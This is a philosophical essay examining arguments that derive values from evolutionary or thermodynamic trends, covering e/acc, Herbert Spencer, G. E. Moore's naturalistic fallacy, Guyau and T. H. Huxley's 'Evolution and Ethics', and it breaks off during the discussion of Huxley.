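# Deriving values from cosmic and evolutionary trends, and the naturalistic fallacy

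## How a trend in nature is turned into a value

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and urges faster technological growth. Two of its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), write in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that it aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a tendency toward larger and smarter civilizations that capture more energy. They base this claim on thermodynamics.

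Since the nineteenth century, a number of thinkers have picked out a direction in evolution, physics or history and concluded that whatever lies further along it is better. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer claimed in 1879 that "more evolved" conduct is better. Others have made similar claims for rising complexity, energy use and growing intelligence, and lately for the replacement of human beings by other minds. Critics often call this the "naturalistic fallacy", a phrase the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore introduced in 1903 for what he saw as the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved.

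### The argument in three lines

Leave out the physics or biology and the argument is short:

1. Nature tends toward X.
2. What nature tends toward is good.
3. So X is good, and we should promote it.

Physicists, biologists and historians can collect evidence on whether nature tends toward X. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that the things nature tends toward are good. That claim is the bridge premise: the premise that links a fact about a trend to a claim about what is good or what people ought to do. (Getting from "X is good" to "we should promote it" takes one more assumption, that people should promote good things, but most people grant it and the dispute seldom turns on it.)

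Writers who argue from trends often leave out the premise that links the trend to a value, which makes their conclusions look like plain science. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics*, Doris Schroeder reconstructs a Spencerian argument of this kind: a person is starving because he is ill, old and poor; natural selection ensures the survival of the fittest; therefore other people ought not to help him. Schroeder points out that both factual premises could be true and the conclusion still would not follow. The argument also needs a premise that equates the ability to survive with moral goodness, and few readers will want to accept that premise once it is stated.

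A value is trend-derived when the only reason offered for it is that some process tends toward the thing valued. Someone who values intelligence because it cures diseases does not hold a trend-derived value, even if intelligence is also increasing. Jezos and bayeslord themselves argue that markets find uses for new technology better than central planners do. That is a claim about consequences, and the evidence for or against it would be the same if the universe had no tendencies at all.

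Stating the bridge premise also shows how broad it is. A commenter on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer, on the grounds that her death is also the will of the universe and the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will feed younger living things. Jezos and bayeslord would presumably reply that they mean the large tendency toward intelligence, and that one woman's tumor is not part of it. That seems fair, but it narrows the premise to one of nature's many tendencies. A defender then needs a reason for choosing that one, and the reason can't be that intelligence is good, since that is what the argument was meant to prove.

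### Five versions of the bridge premise

Defenders have filled in the second line in different ways:

- "Good" simply means whatever the trend favors, so that to call conduct better is to call it more evolved.
- The trend is a reliable sign of the good, though something else makes good things good.
- The trend has become aware of itself in human beings, and this awareness gives them the task of carrying it on.
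- Nothing can stop the trend, so it is right.
- Each kind of living thing has a good that its own nature sets.

Treating a trend as a sign of what is good is easily confused with treating it as what "good" means. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is a sign of fever, and doctors can trust it because they have other ways of telling who is feverish. Philosophers call such a sign a criterion. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) found language in Spencer that would fit either reading. Moore saw no fallacy in using evolution as a criterion, but he thought it nearly useless, because one must settle what is good before checking the sign and would then hardly need it. This argument seems to overlook that people may know what they want from a policy without knowing which policy will deliver it, and a reliable sign would help them. But someone would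 have to show that the sign is reliable by comparing the trend with goods identified in some other way.

In *Transhumanism*, the biologist Julian Huxley (1957) illustrates the idea of a trend that gives people a task by comparing humanity to a managing director suddenly put in charge of "the business of evolution", who was not asked and cannot refuse. Huxley combines two of the versions here, arguing that people have a duty because evolution has become conscious in them, and that they may as well accept it because they are steering evolution whether they like it or not.

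Arguments that appeal to a trend's inevitability often don't praise the outcome. Karl Popper called this view moral futurism. Unlike the others, the claim about living kinds, which is mostly Philippa Foot's, needs no direction of change. It starts from how a species lives, so an owl with poor night vision is a defective owl. An objection to trends as such may therefore not apply to it.

### Facts, values and what lies between

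The bridge premise has to connect facts to values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) lists "good", "bad", "right", "wrong" and "reason" as normative terms, and "pink", "shiny" and "bigger than a bread box" as descriptive ones. "Brains have grown larger over the last few million years" is therefore a descriptive sentence, while "It is good that brains have grown larger" is a normative one. Hume gave the classic warning about moving from descriptive sentences to normative ones. The is–ought gap, a thesis people trace to him, is that no "ought" follows logically from purely factual premises.

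Words such as "brave" and "cruel" both describe a person and judge them, and philosophers call such terms thick. Many words used for trends work the same way, including "higher", "advanced", "progress", and often "evolved". A writer can introduce one of these words as a description, say of organisms with more kinds of cell, and a few pages later use it as praise without having argued that the praise is deserved.

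Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and extrinsic value if its goodness comes from something else. The most familiar extrinsic value is instrumental, the value of a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. One can then ask what is good about pleasure, but at some point the answer has to be "it just is", and whatever that answer applies to is intrinsically good.

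One way to test a value derived from a trend is to ask whether the trend is good for its effects or good in itself. Someone might say, for example, that growing energy use is good. If it is good because energy heats homes and runs hospitals, its value is instrumental, and energy use that benefits nobody has no value. If it is good in itself, Moore's test is to imagine it existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. It is hard to see what would be good about a universe of furnaces with nobody in it to warm, though someone could still defend that view.

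Most philosophers accept that whatever has value has it because of features that can be described without calling anything good or bad. A kind act, for example, may be good because it causes pleasant experiences, and it is a fact that it causes them. A critic of trend-derived values can therefore accept that values rest on facts and still question whether nature's tendency toward something is the kind of feature that makes it good.

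The critic also does not have to reject ethical naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts, which science or ordinary observation can study. Some naturalists compare goodness with water. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because the word "water" does not mean "H2O". Goodness might likewise be a natural property that nobody could find by thinking about the word "good". A naturalist who thinks this property is pleasure has no more reason than Moore had to call rising complexity good, unless complexity is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that philosophers sympathetic to ethical naturalism have typically been wary of drawing moral conclusions from evolutionary history. The confusion arises partly because "naturalistic fallacy" now has several meanings. The database PhilPapers separates three: defining moral concepts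 in non-moral terms, identifying moral properties with non-moral ones, and inferring an "ought" from an "is".

### What "fittest" means

Natural selection requires only that organisms of one kind vary, that some variations help their bearers leave more offspring, and that the offspring inherit them. Over generations, the helpful traits spread. Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" for this process. The phrase has misled people ever since, because outside biology "fit" suggests health, strength or merit.

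Biologists and philosophers of biology use "fitness" in a much narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* starts from a definition on which one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring there. The definition needs repairs, for instance because a steady reproducer can beat an erratic one with the same average. Two offspring in each generation make four descendants after two generations, while one in the first and three in the second make only three. But the repairs all concern numbers of offspring and how they vary, so fitness is still relative to an environment and still implies no merit.

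The peppered moth shows the role of the E. This British moth has a pale speckled form and a dark one, and during the industrial revolution the dark form became common in regions where soot had blackened the trees. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* recounts Bernard Kettlewell's field experiments in the 1950s, which found strong selection against pale moths in polluted woodland and against dark moths in clean woodland. After 1970, as the air became cleaner, the dark form declined rapidly.

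Some biologists doubted that birds were the cause, so the geneticist Michael Majerus ran a larger test in a Cambridgeshire garden over six years. Cook, Grant and colleagues analyzed his data after his death in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Majerus released 4,864 moths at night into netting sleeves around branches, removed the sleeves before dawn, and counted a moth as eaten if it was missing four hours after sunrise. He watched birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. Dark moths were about 9% less likely than pale ones to survive a day (plausible range 3% to 16%), which is enough to explain why their share of the local population fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

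Dark moths were fitter than pale ones in 1880 and less fit in 2000, and only the trees had changed in between. It would be strange to say that being dark was good and then became bad in any sense that should matter to us. Moore argued that if the earth slowly cooled, Darwin's theory would explain equally well how a species we think "infinitely lower" might outlive us, because "fittest" means only fittest to survive. A trait's success is also not a reason to imitate it. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill the cubs they did not father, and this tendency is probably an adaptation, but no one concludes that people should do the same.

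### Entropy and free energy

Some arguments start instead from physics, using the ideas of entropy and the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy measures, roughly, how widely energy and matter have spread out. It rises when cream is stirred into coffee, and further stirring does not separate them again. According to the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, does not fall.

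Free energy is the energy available to do work, such as turning a wheel or building a cell. A lake at the same temperature as the air above it holds an enormous amount of heat, but no engine can run on it, because an engine needs heat to flow from something hotter to something colder. A tank of gasoline holds far less energy but can move a car. Dissipation is the turning of free energy into waste heat, which raises entropy. Living things depend on dissipation. A rabbit eats grass, uses the free energy in it to maintain its body, and warms the air around it. The entropy it adds to its surroundings more than offsets the order it maintains in its body, so life is compatible with the second law.

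The e/acc claim is much stronger than that. The online essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* sums it up as a principle of thermodynamics that favors ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, along with lifelike things such as countries and markets. Whether physics contains such a principle is a technical question. Either way, "favors" here means "makes more probable". The equations don't rank states by worth, and heat is "waste" only to someone who had a use for the energy.

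### Existence, continuation, goodness

Writers on this subject often combine three separate questions in one sentence: whether a trend exists, whether it will continue, and whether it is good. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria, for example, have been spreading for decades and will very likely continue to, but almost everyone thinks this is bad.

Moore argued against Spencer that a real trend can still stop, by distinguishing a law from a history. Natural selection is a law, because given certain conditions, certain results always follow. The long development from simple creatures to human beings is a history, which happened because the starting conditions were of a particular sort. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline or our extinction. Moore complained that Spencer treated the history as though it had the dignity of the law. How much this objection matters depends on the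 bridge premise. Someone who thinks the trend is right because nothing can stop it needs it to continue, but someone who holds that "good" means "more evolved" could accept that evolution might reverse and call the result worse.

The fact that something will happen is also no reason to want it. The physicist J. D. Bernal (1970), in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, first published in 1929, wrote of "the future of desire and the future of fate" and thought that human reason had never learned to tell them apart. Knowing what will happen is still useful. A town that expects a flood builds a levee, though its people's wish not to drown does not come from the forecast. Moore allowed that the theory of evolution could help ethics in this modest way, by showing what people can attain and by what means.

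Biologists dispute whether evolution has any overall direction, and physicists may reject the thermodynamic principle behind e/acc. If evolution has no direction or the principle is false, the arguments that rely on that trend or principle fail before any question of value comes up. The rest of the discussion assumes, for the sake of argument, that the trends are real and as strong as their admirers believe, and examines whether that would make their outcomes good.

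## Spencer's claim that more evolved conduct is better

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer tried to put morality on a scientific basis. He thought people were ceasing to believe that moral rules came from God, and he feared the old rules would lose their authority before anyone had new ones to offer. The book opens the last part of his "Synthetic Philosophy", a series that applied one theory of evolution to nature, mind and society. He published it out of order because he worried that his health would fail before he reached ethics, which he regarded as the purpose of the series.

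Spencer's theory of evolution was much broader than Darwin's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, David Weinstein quotes his definition of evolution as a change from "an incoherent homogeneity to a coherent heterogeneity", during which matter draws together and motion dissipates. Something evolves, in this sense, when its parts become more different from one another and more closely connected. A fertilized egg does this as it grows into a chicken, and Spencer thought that the earth, languages and governments did it too. He considered natural selection only one of the causes. He also believed that children inherit abilities their parents acquired through practice, which biologists no longer accept as a general account of evolution.

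### Acts adjusted to ends

Spencer defines conduct as "acts adjusted to ends", which leaves out purposeless movements such as those of an epileptic fit. He begins with animals, since they also adjust acts to ends, and considers their conduct more evolved the better they do this. An infusorium, a microscopic water creature, swims at random, and nearly all infusoria soon starve or get eaten. A codfish hunts for whatever it happens to notice nearby, and must lay a million eggs for two young to reach breeding age. An elephant can find food at a distance, fight off attackers, warn its herd and brush away flies with a branch.

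Better-adjusted acts usually prolong life, but length alone is a poor measure, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing almost nothing. Spencer therefore multiplies length by breadth, which is roughly how much a creature does in a given time, to get a quantity of life. He gives no unit for breadth, so the product can't be calculated, though the comparisons he wants to make are often clear enough.

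Spencer then extends the scale to human beings and puts "civilized" people above "savages", because they eat and dress better, live in better houses and make longer plans. He now uses "higher" as praise as well as description, without having argued for the praise.

Spencer holds that a creature's conduct can serve its own life, the lives of its offspring and the lives of those around it. He calls conduct imperfectly evolved when it serves some lives at the expense of others, as when a hawk can feed its young only by killing small birds. Such conduct could still change so that each creature met its ends without stopping others from meeting theirs, which would increase the total amount of life. Spencer thinks human beings can come near this only in permanently peaceful societies, and that their conduct is more evolved still if they also help one another. He concludes that conduct "gains ethical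 sanction" as people become less warlike and more industrial, and come to live by cooperation and mutual aid.

Spencer's measure of how evolved conduct is seems to change partway through this argument. A hawk that gets better at catching birds lives longer and raises more young, so its conduct is more evolved by the standard Spencer applied to the elephant. Once he counts everybody's life together, the same improvement may lower the total. Natural selection favors the better hawk whatever happens to the total. To show that evolution heads toward the greatest total, Spencer has to rely mostly on human history, in which he saw warring tribes merge into trading nations. Weinstein notes that by the end of his life Spencer was much less confident that industrial societies would avoid war.

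In a later chapter, Spencer tries to show that moral conduct also fits his general definition of evolution. An honest merchant pays the exact sum on the agreed day, so his acts are definite and coherent, while nobody can predict whether a dishonest one will pay. A man who looks after a family and takes part in politics does more kinds of thing than one who only feeds himself. These examples fit the definition, but a swindler who spends ten years building up false accounts and keeps every appointment also acts in a coherent, definite and varied way.

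### Why Spencer brings in pleasure

The third chapter starts from the word "good". A good knife cuts, a good umbrella keeps off the rain, and a good jump achieves what the jumper was trying to do. Spencer infers that "good" always means well adapted to some end, and that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct. *Mr. Herbert Spencer's "Data of Ethics"* (1880), a review in The Spectator, objected that moral acts involve something that useful things do not, as anyone can see by replacing "good" and "bad" with "right" and "wrong". This seems correct. A poisoner may adapt means to ends perfectly. Spencer would answer that the ends must include other people's lives, but then the choice of ends makes the conduct good, and he still has to defend that choice.

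Spencer acknowledges that in calling life-promoting acts good, he has assumed that life is worth living. A pessimist who thinks life is a misfortune, he says, should condemn whatever prolongs it. On his view, whether conduct is good therefore depends on whether evolution has been "a mistake".

Spencer argues that pessimists and optimists both think life is good if it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable feeling, and differ only over whether it does. To persuade doubters, he asks whether we would still count theft as a crime if having his pocket picked made a man joyful and improved his prospects, or still praise nursing the sick if it always made them suffer more. He concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

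The book therefore contains two arguments for peaceful, cooperative conduct. The argument from direction goes like this:

1. Evolution leads toward conduct that gives the most life to oneself, one's offspring and one's fellows.
2. Conduct is better the further it has gone in that direction.
3. So peaceful, cooperative conduct is better.

The argument from pleasure reaches the same place by another road:

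1. Conduct is good if it brings more pleasure than pain, counting everyone it affects.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
3. More evolved conduct produces more life.
4. So more evolved conduct is good.

In the argument from direction, evolution is the standard of what is better, whereas in the argument from pleasure it is only a sign of where pleasure lies, and a sign can mislead. If evolution were steadily filling the world with creatures that suffered more than they enjoyed, someone who relied on direction would have to call their conduct better and better, while someone who relied on pleasure would call it worse and conclude that evolution had been a mistake.

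Spencer has a biological reason for trusting the sign. A species that enjoyed what harmed it and hated what kept it alive would soon die out, so the species that survive must mostly enjoy what is good for them. He acknowledges exceptions, such as drunkenness and tiring but useful work. He attributes them to the change from small nomadic bands to large settled societies, which was so great that human nature has not yet adjusted to it. He expects that people will in time come to enjoy everything social life requires of them. He had held a similar view since *Social Statics* (1851), in which he wrote "so surely must man become perfect" (quoted in The Victorian Web).

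Spencer needs the survival argument to show that animals' good feelings outweigh their bad ones, but it shows only that they would feel better when they eat than when they starve. An animal that is hungry and frightened for most of the day, and relieved only briefly after each meal, may survive very well. And if a codfish lays a million eggs for every two offspring that survive to breed, most of the cod that ever feel anything die soon afterwards.

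### Absolute and relative ethics

Spencer calls the moral code of a fully evolved society absolute ethics. An act is absolutely right if it brings pleasure and causes no one pain, as when a healthy mother nurses her baby, or when someone warns a stranger on a train that he is getting off at the wrong station. Most of what we do doesn't meet this standard. Dismissing a servant who steals hurts the servant, but keeping him hurts everyone else, so dismissal is at best the least wrong choice. Spencer calls such acts relatively right.

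Spencer admits that in countless cases no method of estimation can show which course is least wrong. He gives the example of a tenant farmer who might be evicted for voting against his landlord's wishes. The farmer owes his country an honest vote, but he also owes his children a home.

Spencer still thinks we should work out the ethics of perfectly adapted people before the ethics of the rest of us. He compares this to physics and medicine. Physicists worked out the lever by imagining a rod that never bends, and only later allowed for real materials. Doctors must know how a healthy heart beats before they can call a pulse too fast. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that we can't imagine what perfectly moral people would be like, and that a code written for them would be a poor guide for people with our desires. Spencer gives Sidgwick some support when he says that a completely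 truthful person among treacherous people would come to ruin.

Spencer defines an absolutely right act by its freedom from pain, so he does not make the fully evolved society the standard merely because evolution ends there, as the argument from direction would. If evolution ended in perfectly organized misery, its last stage would contain no absolutely right acts.

### Moore's reading

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore examines Spencer's text almost sentence by sentence, beginning with the claim that conduct gains ethical sanction as it becomes more peaceful, which Spencer presents as an implication of the theory of evolution. Moore replies that the theory shows only that some conduct is more evolved, and that Spencer argues for this at length and then announces that he has proved something about ethics. Taken strictly, Spencer's words equate having moral approval with being more evolved,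 which is the naturalistic fallacy.

Moore thinks Spencer's language is too loose for the equation to be treated as his settled view, and says only that it influenced him. In the third chapter, Moore says, Spencer "appears, not as an Evolutionist, but as a Hedonist", that is, someone who holds that pleasure alone is good in itself. Degree of evolution can then be at most a criterion of goodness, and only if Spencer can prove that more evolved conduct is always pleasanter on the whole.

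Moore next asks whether Spencer is a consistent hedonist, and here *Naturalistic Ethics* contains his best argument. Spencer seems to think two conditions are enough to make more evolved conduct better: it produces more life, and life contains a balance of pleasure. But a small quantity of intense life could hold more pleasure than a huge quantity of life that was barely worth living. Suppose the earth could support at most 500 units of life, and compare three ways of using it:

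| | Units of life | Pleasure minus pain, per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and intense | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Large and barely worth living | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Large and mildly pleasant | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

A hedonist must prefer 100 units of intense life to 500 that are barely worth living, because the total pleasure is twice as high. But both of Spencer's conditions hold for the 500 units, so by his rule the conduct that leads to them is better. The first and last rows have equal pleasure, so a hedonist has no reason to choose between them, but by Spencer's rule the one with more life is better. This would mean that he values quantity of life for its own sake, as well as pleasure.

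The conflict disappears if pleasure per unit of life never falls as life increases. More generally, more life brings more total pleasure only if life grows by a larger factor than the factor by which pleasure per unit falls. Between the first and second rows, life grows fivefold but pleasure per unit falls tenfold. Spencer never shows that this can't happen.

Spencer could perhaps reply that an intense life is also a broad one. He describes a human life as an aggregate of "thought, feeling, and action", so 100 units of intense life may be several hundred once we count the feeling. But pain is feeling too, so a refugee's year may contain far more thought, feeling and action than a contented gardener's, and so be broader, without being happier.

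Spencer doesn't consistently say that his two conditions are enough. In one passage he writes that conduct should preserve life "only supposing that life brings more happiness than misery", which makes a surplus of pleasure necessary but not sufficient. But he also says that anyone who thinks the good in life exceeds the evil must approve of conduct that fosters life, and Moore can fairly cite that sentence as evidence that Spencer thought the conditions were enough. Spencer probably wrote both because he never considered a case in which more life would mean less pleasure.

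### Weinstein's defense

Weinstein writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Moore "erroneously" concluded that Spencer had confused mere survival with goodness, and that this helped ruin Spencer's reputation. Weinstein reads Spencer as a liberal utilitarian, someone who judges institutions by the happiness they produce and thinks that strong individual rights produce the most.

The best evidence that Spencer was a utilitarian is a letter he wrote to John Stuart Mill in 1863, protesting that Mill had made him sound like an opponent of utilitarianism. He agreed that happiness is the ultimate end and objected only to aiming at it directly. He thought a moral scientist could work out from the laws of life which kinds of act always produce happiness, and that people should follow the resulting rules without recalculating each time. Thirty years later, when T. H. Huxley attacked evolutionary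 ethics, Spencer replied that "fittest" and "best" don't mean the same thing. Sidgwick, W. D. Ross and others of the period also took Spencer for a utilitarian. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Herbert Spencer*, the philosopher Hastings Rashdall agreed with Moore that Spencer confused explaining morality with justifying it.

*The Data of Ethics* has passages that support both sides. Besides the one about ethical sanction, Moore could point to the summary of the third chapter, in which Spencer says that the goal of the natural evolution of conduct is also the ideal standard of conduct. Weinstein could point to Spencer's question whether evolution was a mistake, which would make no sense if Spencer thought "better" meant "more evolved". He could also point to Spencer's treatment of conflicting moral feelings. Following the ethnography of his day, Spencer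 supposes that a Fijian thinks murder honorable, and asks how an Englishman could show that his own horror of murder is the better guide. Spencer says the only possible answer is that one feeling leads to well-being and the other to suffering, not that the Englishman's feeling is more evolved.

This second example matters because both feelings evolved. Sidgwick had already argued in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876) that the evolved origin of morality supports no particular moral doctrine, since all the competing principles must have evolved. Spencer's handling of the Fijian suggests that he agreed, at least when thinking about specific cases.

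So Weinstein seems right about Spencer's main view, but he overstates his quarrel with Moore, who came to nearly the same conclusion. Moore ends his discussion of Spencer in *Naturalistic Ethics* by suggesting that Spencer's main view was probably that pleasure is the sole good and the direction of evolution the best criterion for getting it. Moore's remaining charge is that Spencer found it absurd to call painful conduct good because he thought "good" simply means "pleasant". Showing that Spencer was a utilitarian doesn't answer this, since a utilitarian may or may not make that mistake. Moore adds that the reversed examples prove only that pleasure, as far as it goes, is good and pain bad, and leave open whether anything else is good.

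On this reading, Spencer supports peace and cooperation because they bring happiness, not because evolution tends toward them. To link evolution to what is better, he needs the factual premise that evolution reliably increases happiness, and he had too little evidence for it.

### Policy and the "social Darwinist" label

Spencer's central political principle was equal freedom, "the liberty of each, limited by the like liberty of all". From it he derived rights to life and liberty that no government may override, and he concluded that the state should do little beyond protecting people from force and fraud.

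He also opposed public relief for the poor, sometimes in harsh terms. In *The Man Versus the State* (1884) he complained that the law made hardworking citizens pay so "that the good-for-nothings might not suffer". The historian Richard Hofstadter called his social thought a "biological apology for laissez-faire", and Spencer is still called a "social Darwinist". Weinstein blames the harsh language mostly on the 1884 book's polemic against socialism. But Spencer also warns in *The Data of Ethics* against arrangements that "shield inferiority from the evils it entails". This warning is uncomfortably close to the argument about the starving man that Schroeder reconstructs.

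The label is still misleading. Spencer didn't admire conquest or think the strong were entitled to crush the weak, since he believed the highest conduct could appear only as war died out. He didn't object to kindness either. His example of a good person is someone who nurses the sick and helps the unfortunate support themselves, and he objected mainly to the government forcing people to help. Even when he defends letting the inferior suffer, he appeals to happiness. He says capable creatures are happier, so a species is happier if its capable members leave more offspring. This argument is cruel and probably bad, but he doesn't claim that the weak should lose because they lose in nature.

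The theory also settled fewer political questions than Spencer hoped. As a young man he thought equal freedom gave citizens a right to ignore the state, gave everyone the vote and ruled out private ownership of land. He later abandoned all three views. Weinstein points out that he dropped public ownership of land because he decided it would have bad effects, not because he found a mistake in the deduction. Merz (1906), in *Of the Good*, reports Spencer's admission that evolution had not given ethics the results he had hoped for.

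### Guyau's plainer version

Moore thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was a clearer example of the naturalistic fallacy than Spencer. Guyau supports this reading in the conclusion of his 1885 book, *Outline of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction*, where he says that "from nature we drew out a morality". His principle is the most intensive and extensive life possible, in body and mind.

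He bases this on the claim that life, like fire, "only preserves itself by communicating itself". People have children, share their thoughts and want company in joy and grief because they have surplus energy. Pleasure follows, but they need not be aiming at it. What we call duty is the outward pressure of this energy once we become aware of it.

Guyau thus removes the part of Spencer's theory that could overrule evolution. Spencer could judge that more life had made a crowded, miserable world worse, but Guyau has no such test, because he treats pleasure as something that comes with living more fully. When a fuller life conflicts with a narrower one, the fuller life takes precedence. He values an expanding life because life tends to expand, so he derives this value from a trend in the strict sense.

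Guyau can also be read as making a weaker claim. He says he is looking for an "equivalent" of obligation for people who no longer believe in absolute moral laws, and explaining what moves us to help others doesn't necessarily mean claiming that we ought to. But on this reading he has little to say to a person whose surplus energy moves him to conquer his neighbors instead. Guyau answers that pure egoism is a "mutilation of the self" and that human beings can't be happy outside society, though a conqueror with loyal friends and a devoted army might not feel mutilated.

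## T. H. Huxley's case that ethics must resist the cosmic process

Spencer and Guyau both expected nature to support morality. The zoologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender and the grandfather of Julian Huxley, came to think that nature mostly works against it. He argued this in "Evolution and Ethics", the Romanes lecture he gave at Oxford on May 18, 1893.

Huxley had once been more hopeful. *Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to his moral writings in the online Huxley File, includes an 1860 letter in which he says that the "absolute justice of the system of things" is as clear to him as any scientific fact. In the lecture, he observes that the wicked often prosper and that thousands of innocent people may suffer for one person's crime. He also thinks that suffering increases as animals become more highly organized, and that civilized humans suffer most.

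Huxley calls the whole course of nature, from the formation of suns to the growth of a bean, the cosmic process. Among living things, its most characteristic feature is the struggle for existence. He contrasts the cosmic process with the ethical process, by which sympathy, custom and law restrain the struggle between members of a society. He argues against writers who thought that because competition had improved plants and animals, it would also improve society if governments left it alone.

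### The thief and the murderer

Huxley accepts that moral feelings evolved. But immoral feelings evolved as well, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". His argument takes his opponents' reasoning and applies it to a case they would not like:

1. Suppose that evolution's having produced our kind feelings is a reason to act on them.
2. Evolution produced our cruel feelings too.
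3. So we have the same reason to act on our cruel feelings.

Almost nobody accepts the conclusion, so the supposition must be wrong. Huxley adds that fully explaining how our sense of beauty arose would not make anything more or less beautiful.

Sidgwick had said much the same in 1876. The literary scholar David Goslee, in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation* (2004), reads the passage as a version of Hume's point about deriving "ought" from "is", though he doubts we can tell how far Huxley was aware of it. Huxley's argument is narrower than Hume's. Even someone who thinks facts can support values would have to explain why having evolved supports generosity and not jealousy.

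A defender might answer that we should trust only the evolved feelings that natural selection is now strengthening. This would separate some feelings from others, but it is open to Huxley's next objection.

### When lichens are the fittest

Some people reasoned that because plants and animals had reached a higher organization through the survival of the fittest, human beings should rely on the same process to perfect themselves. Huxley blames this reasoning on the ambiguity of the word "fittest". If our hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be nothing but lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that color snow red. If it warmed, the valleys around Oxford might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle.

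Huxley had made the point about cooling as early as 1864, and Moore used much the same example ten years after the lecture. In an 1890 letter reproduced in *Jungle versus Garden*, Huxley complains that the phrase "survival of the fittest" has done much harm, because natural selection can also work toward degradation. He cites epizoa, parasites that live on the outside of other animals. In his notes to the lecture, he mentions the parasite *Lernaea*, which is limbless and looks like a worm, although it belongs to a group of active animals with many limbs.

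Spencer agreed with Huxley about the biology. *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, by the philosopher Andrew Seth (1893), quotes an essay from some twenty years earlier in which Spencer explains that size, strength and intelligence usually reduce an animal's fertility, so a species that can live without them does better to lose them. Spencer thought such cases outnumbered all others. Huxley's lichens therefore count against the slogan more than against Spencer's main view, that happiness is the measure of whether evolution has gone well.

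They do count against anyone who thinks that selection makes things better whatever the conditions. If such a person claims only that selection has favored better things on the earth we have, with oaks and horses as well as lichens, they are judging the oak better than the lichen by some other standard, and they could have done so without mentioning selection.

### Ethics against the struggle

Huxley next claims that good conduct is the opposite of what wins the struggle for existence. Early humans succeeded partly through qualities they shared with "the ape and the tiger", such as cunning and, when angry, ferocity. These qualities became defects in organized society. Civilized people call the impulses sins and punish many of the resulting acts as crimes, sometimes by hanging. Pushing others aside helps a person win the struggle, but ethical conduct requires self-restraint and helping others,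 so that as many people as possible are fit to survive.

Huxley concludes that a society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process. He thinks imitating it, as the individualists of his day wanted to, would only bring back the struggle for existence. He also rejects running away from it, and much of the lecture is a history of people who tried. Indian sages and Greek Stoics had seen that the world doesn't treat people as they deserve, and in his account both ended by withdrawing from it. The Buddhist sought Nirvana, and the Stoic *apatheia*, a state in which desire no longer moves the will.

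Huxley thinks modern people can resist the cosmic process more effectively because science has given them more power over nature. People turned "the brother of the wolf" into a sheepdog, and he believes the same intelligence should be able to tame some of our savagery. He doesn't expect a final victory, because he thinks the earth's upward course will one day reverse.

### Whether the argument needs a hostile nature

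Huxley makes two claims without distinguishing them. The logical claim is that evolution supplies no reason to prefer good to evil, and the empirical claim is that evolution works against ethics. His call to combat the cosmic process depends on the empirical claim. But his examples, that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does and that lichens might be the fittest survivors in a colder climate, support the logical claim whether or not nature is hostile to ethics.

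On a planet where selection always favored kindness, thieves would leave no children and cruel people would die young. Huxley's empirical claim that the cosmic process opposes ethics would be false there, and the inhabitants would have nothing to combat. But "because kind people have more children" would be as poor an explanation of why kindness is better than cruelty there as it is here. If the climate then changed and cruel people began to have more children, anyone who had relied on that explanation would have to say that cruelty was now better.

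Huxley offers some support for this when he discusses the Stoics. They told people to live according to nature, but by human "nature" they meant mainly reason, which they ranked above appetite and passion. Huxley thinks their ethics might have been exactly the same if they had believed in a special creation, or in a universe that never changed.

Huxley's empirical claim that nature rewards ruthlessness doesn't by itself create a duty to combat the cosmic process. A ruthless person could accept the claim and welcome it. Huxley also needs the premise that ruthlessness is bad, which he takes from what he regards as general agreement among thoughtful people. He compares moral judgments to the intuition that something is beautiful, and he doesn't try to say where they get their authority. Seth, who admired the lecture, thought this was a serious gap and filled it by concluding that moral life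 must be the purpose of the universe. Huxley's argument doesn't need that conclusion, because one can show that a standard doesn't come from evolution without knowing where it does come from.

The empirical claim is also the weaker of the two as Huxley states it. He writes that goodness is opposed "in all respects" to what succeeds in the struggle for existence, yet he lists sociability among the qualities that helped early human beings succeed. He says that the cosmic process has "no sort of relation to moral ends", but he also calls it the headquarters of morality's enemy, which implies that it is related to those ends by opposing them. Seth points out that nature seems to reward some virtues, such as temperance, since drunkards damage their health. But he thinks it rewards only a few, and that truthfulness and justice get no such help outside human society.

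### The garden

Several critics asked how ethics could oppose the process that had produced it. Spencer asked what had produced ethical man, if not the cosmic process. Huxley had already conceded in a note to the lecture that, strictly speaking, social life and the ethical process are "part and parcel of the general process of evolution", just as the governor of a steam engine, which keeps it from running too fast, is part of the engine.

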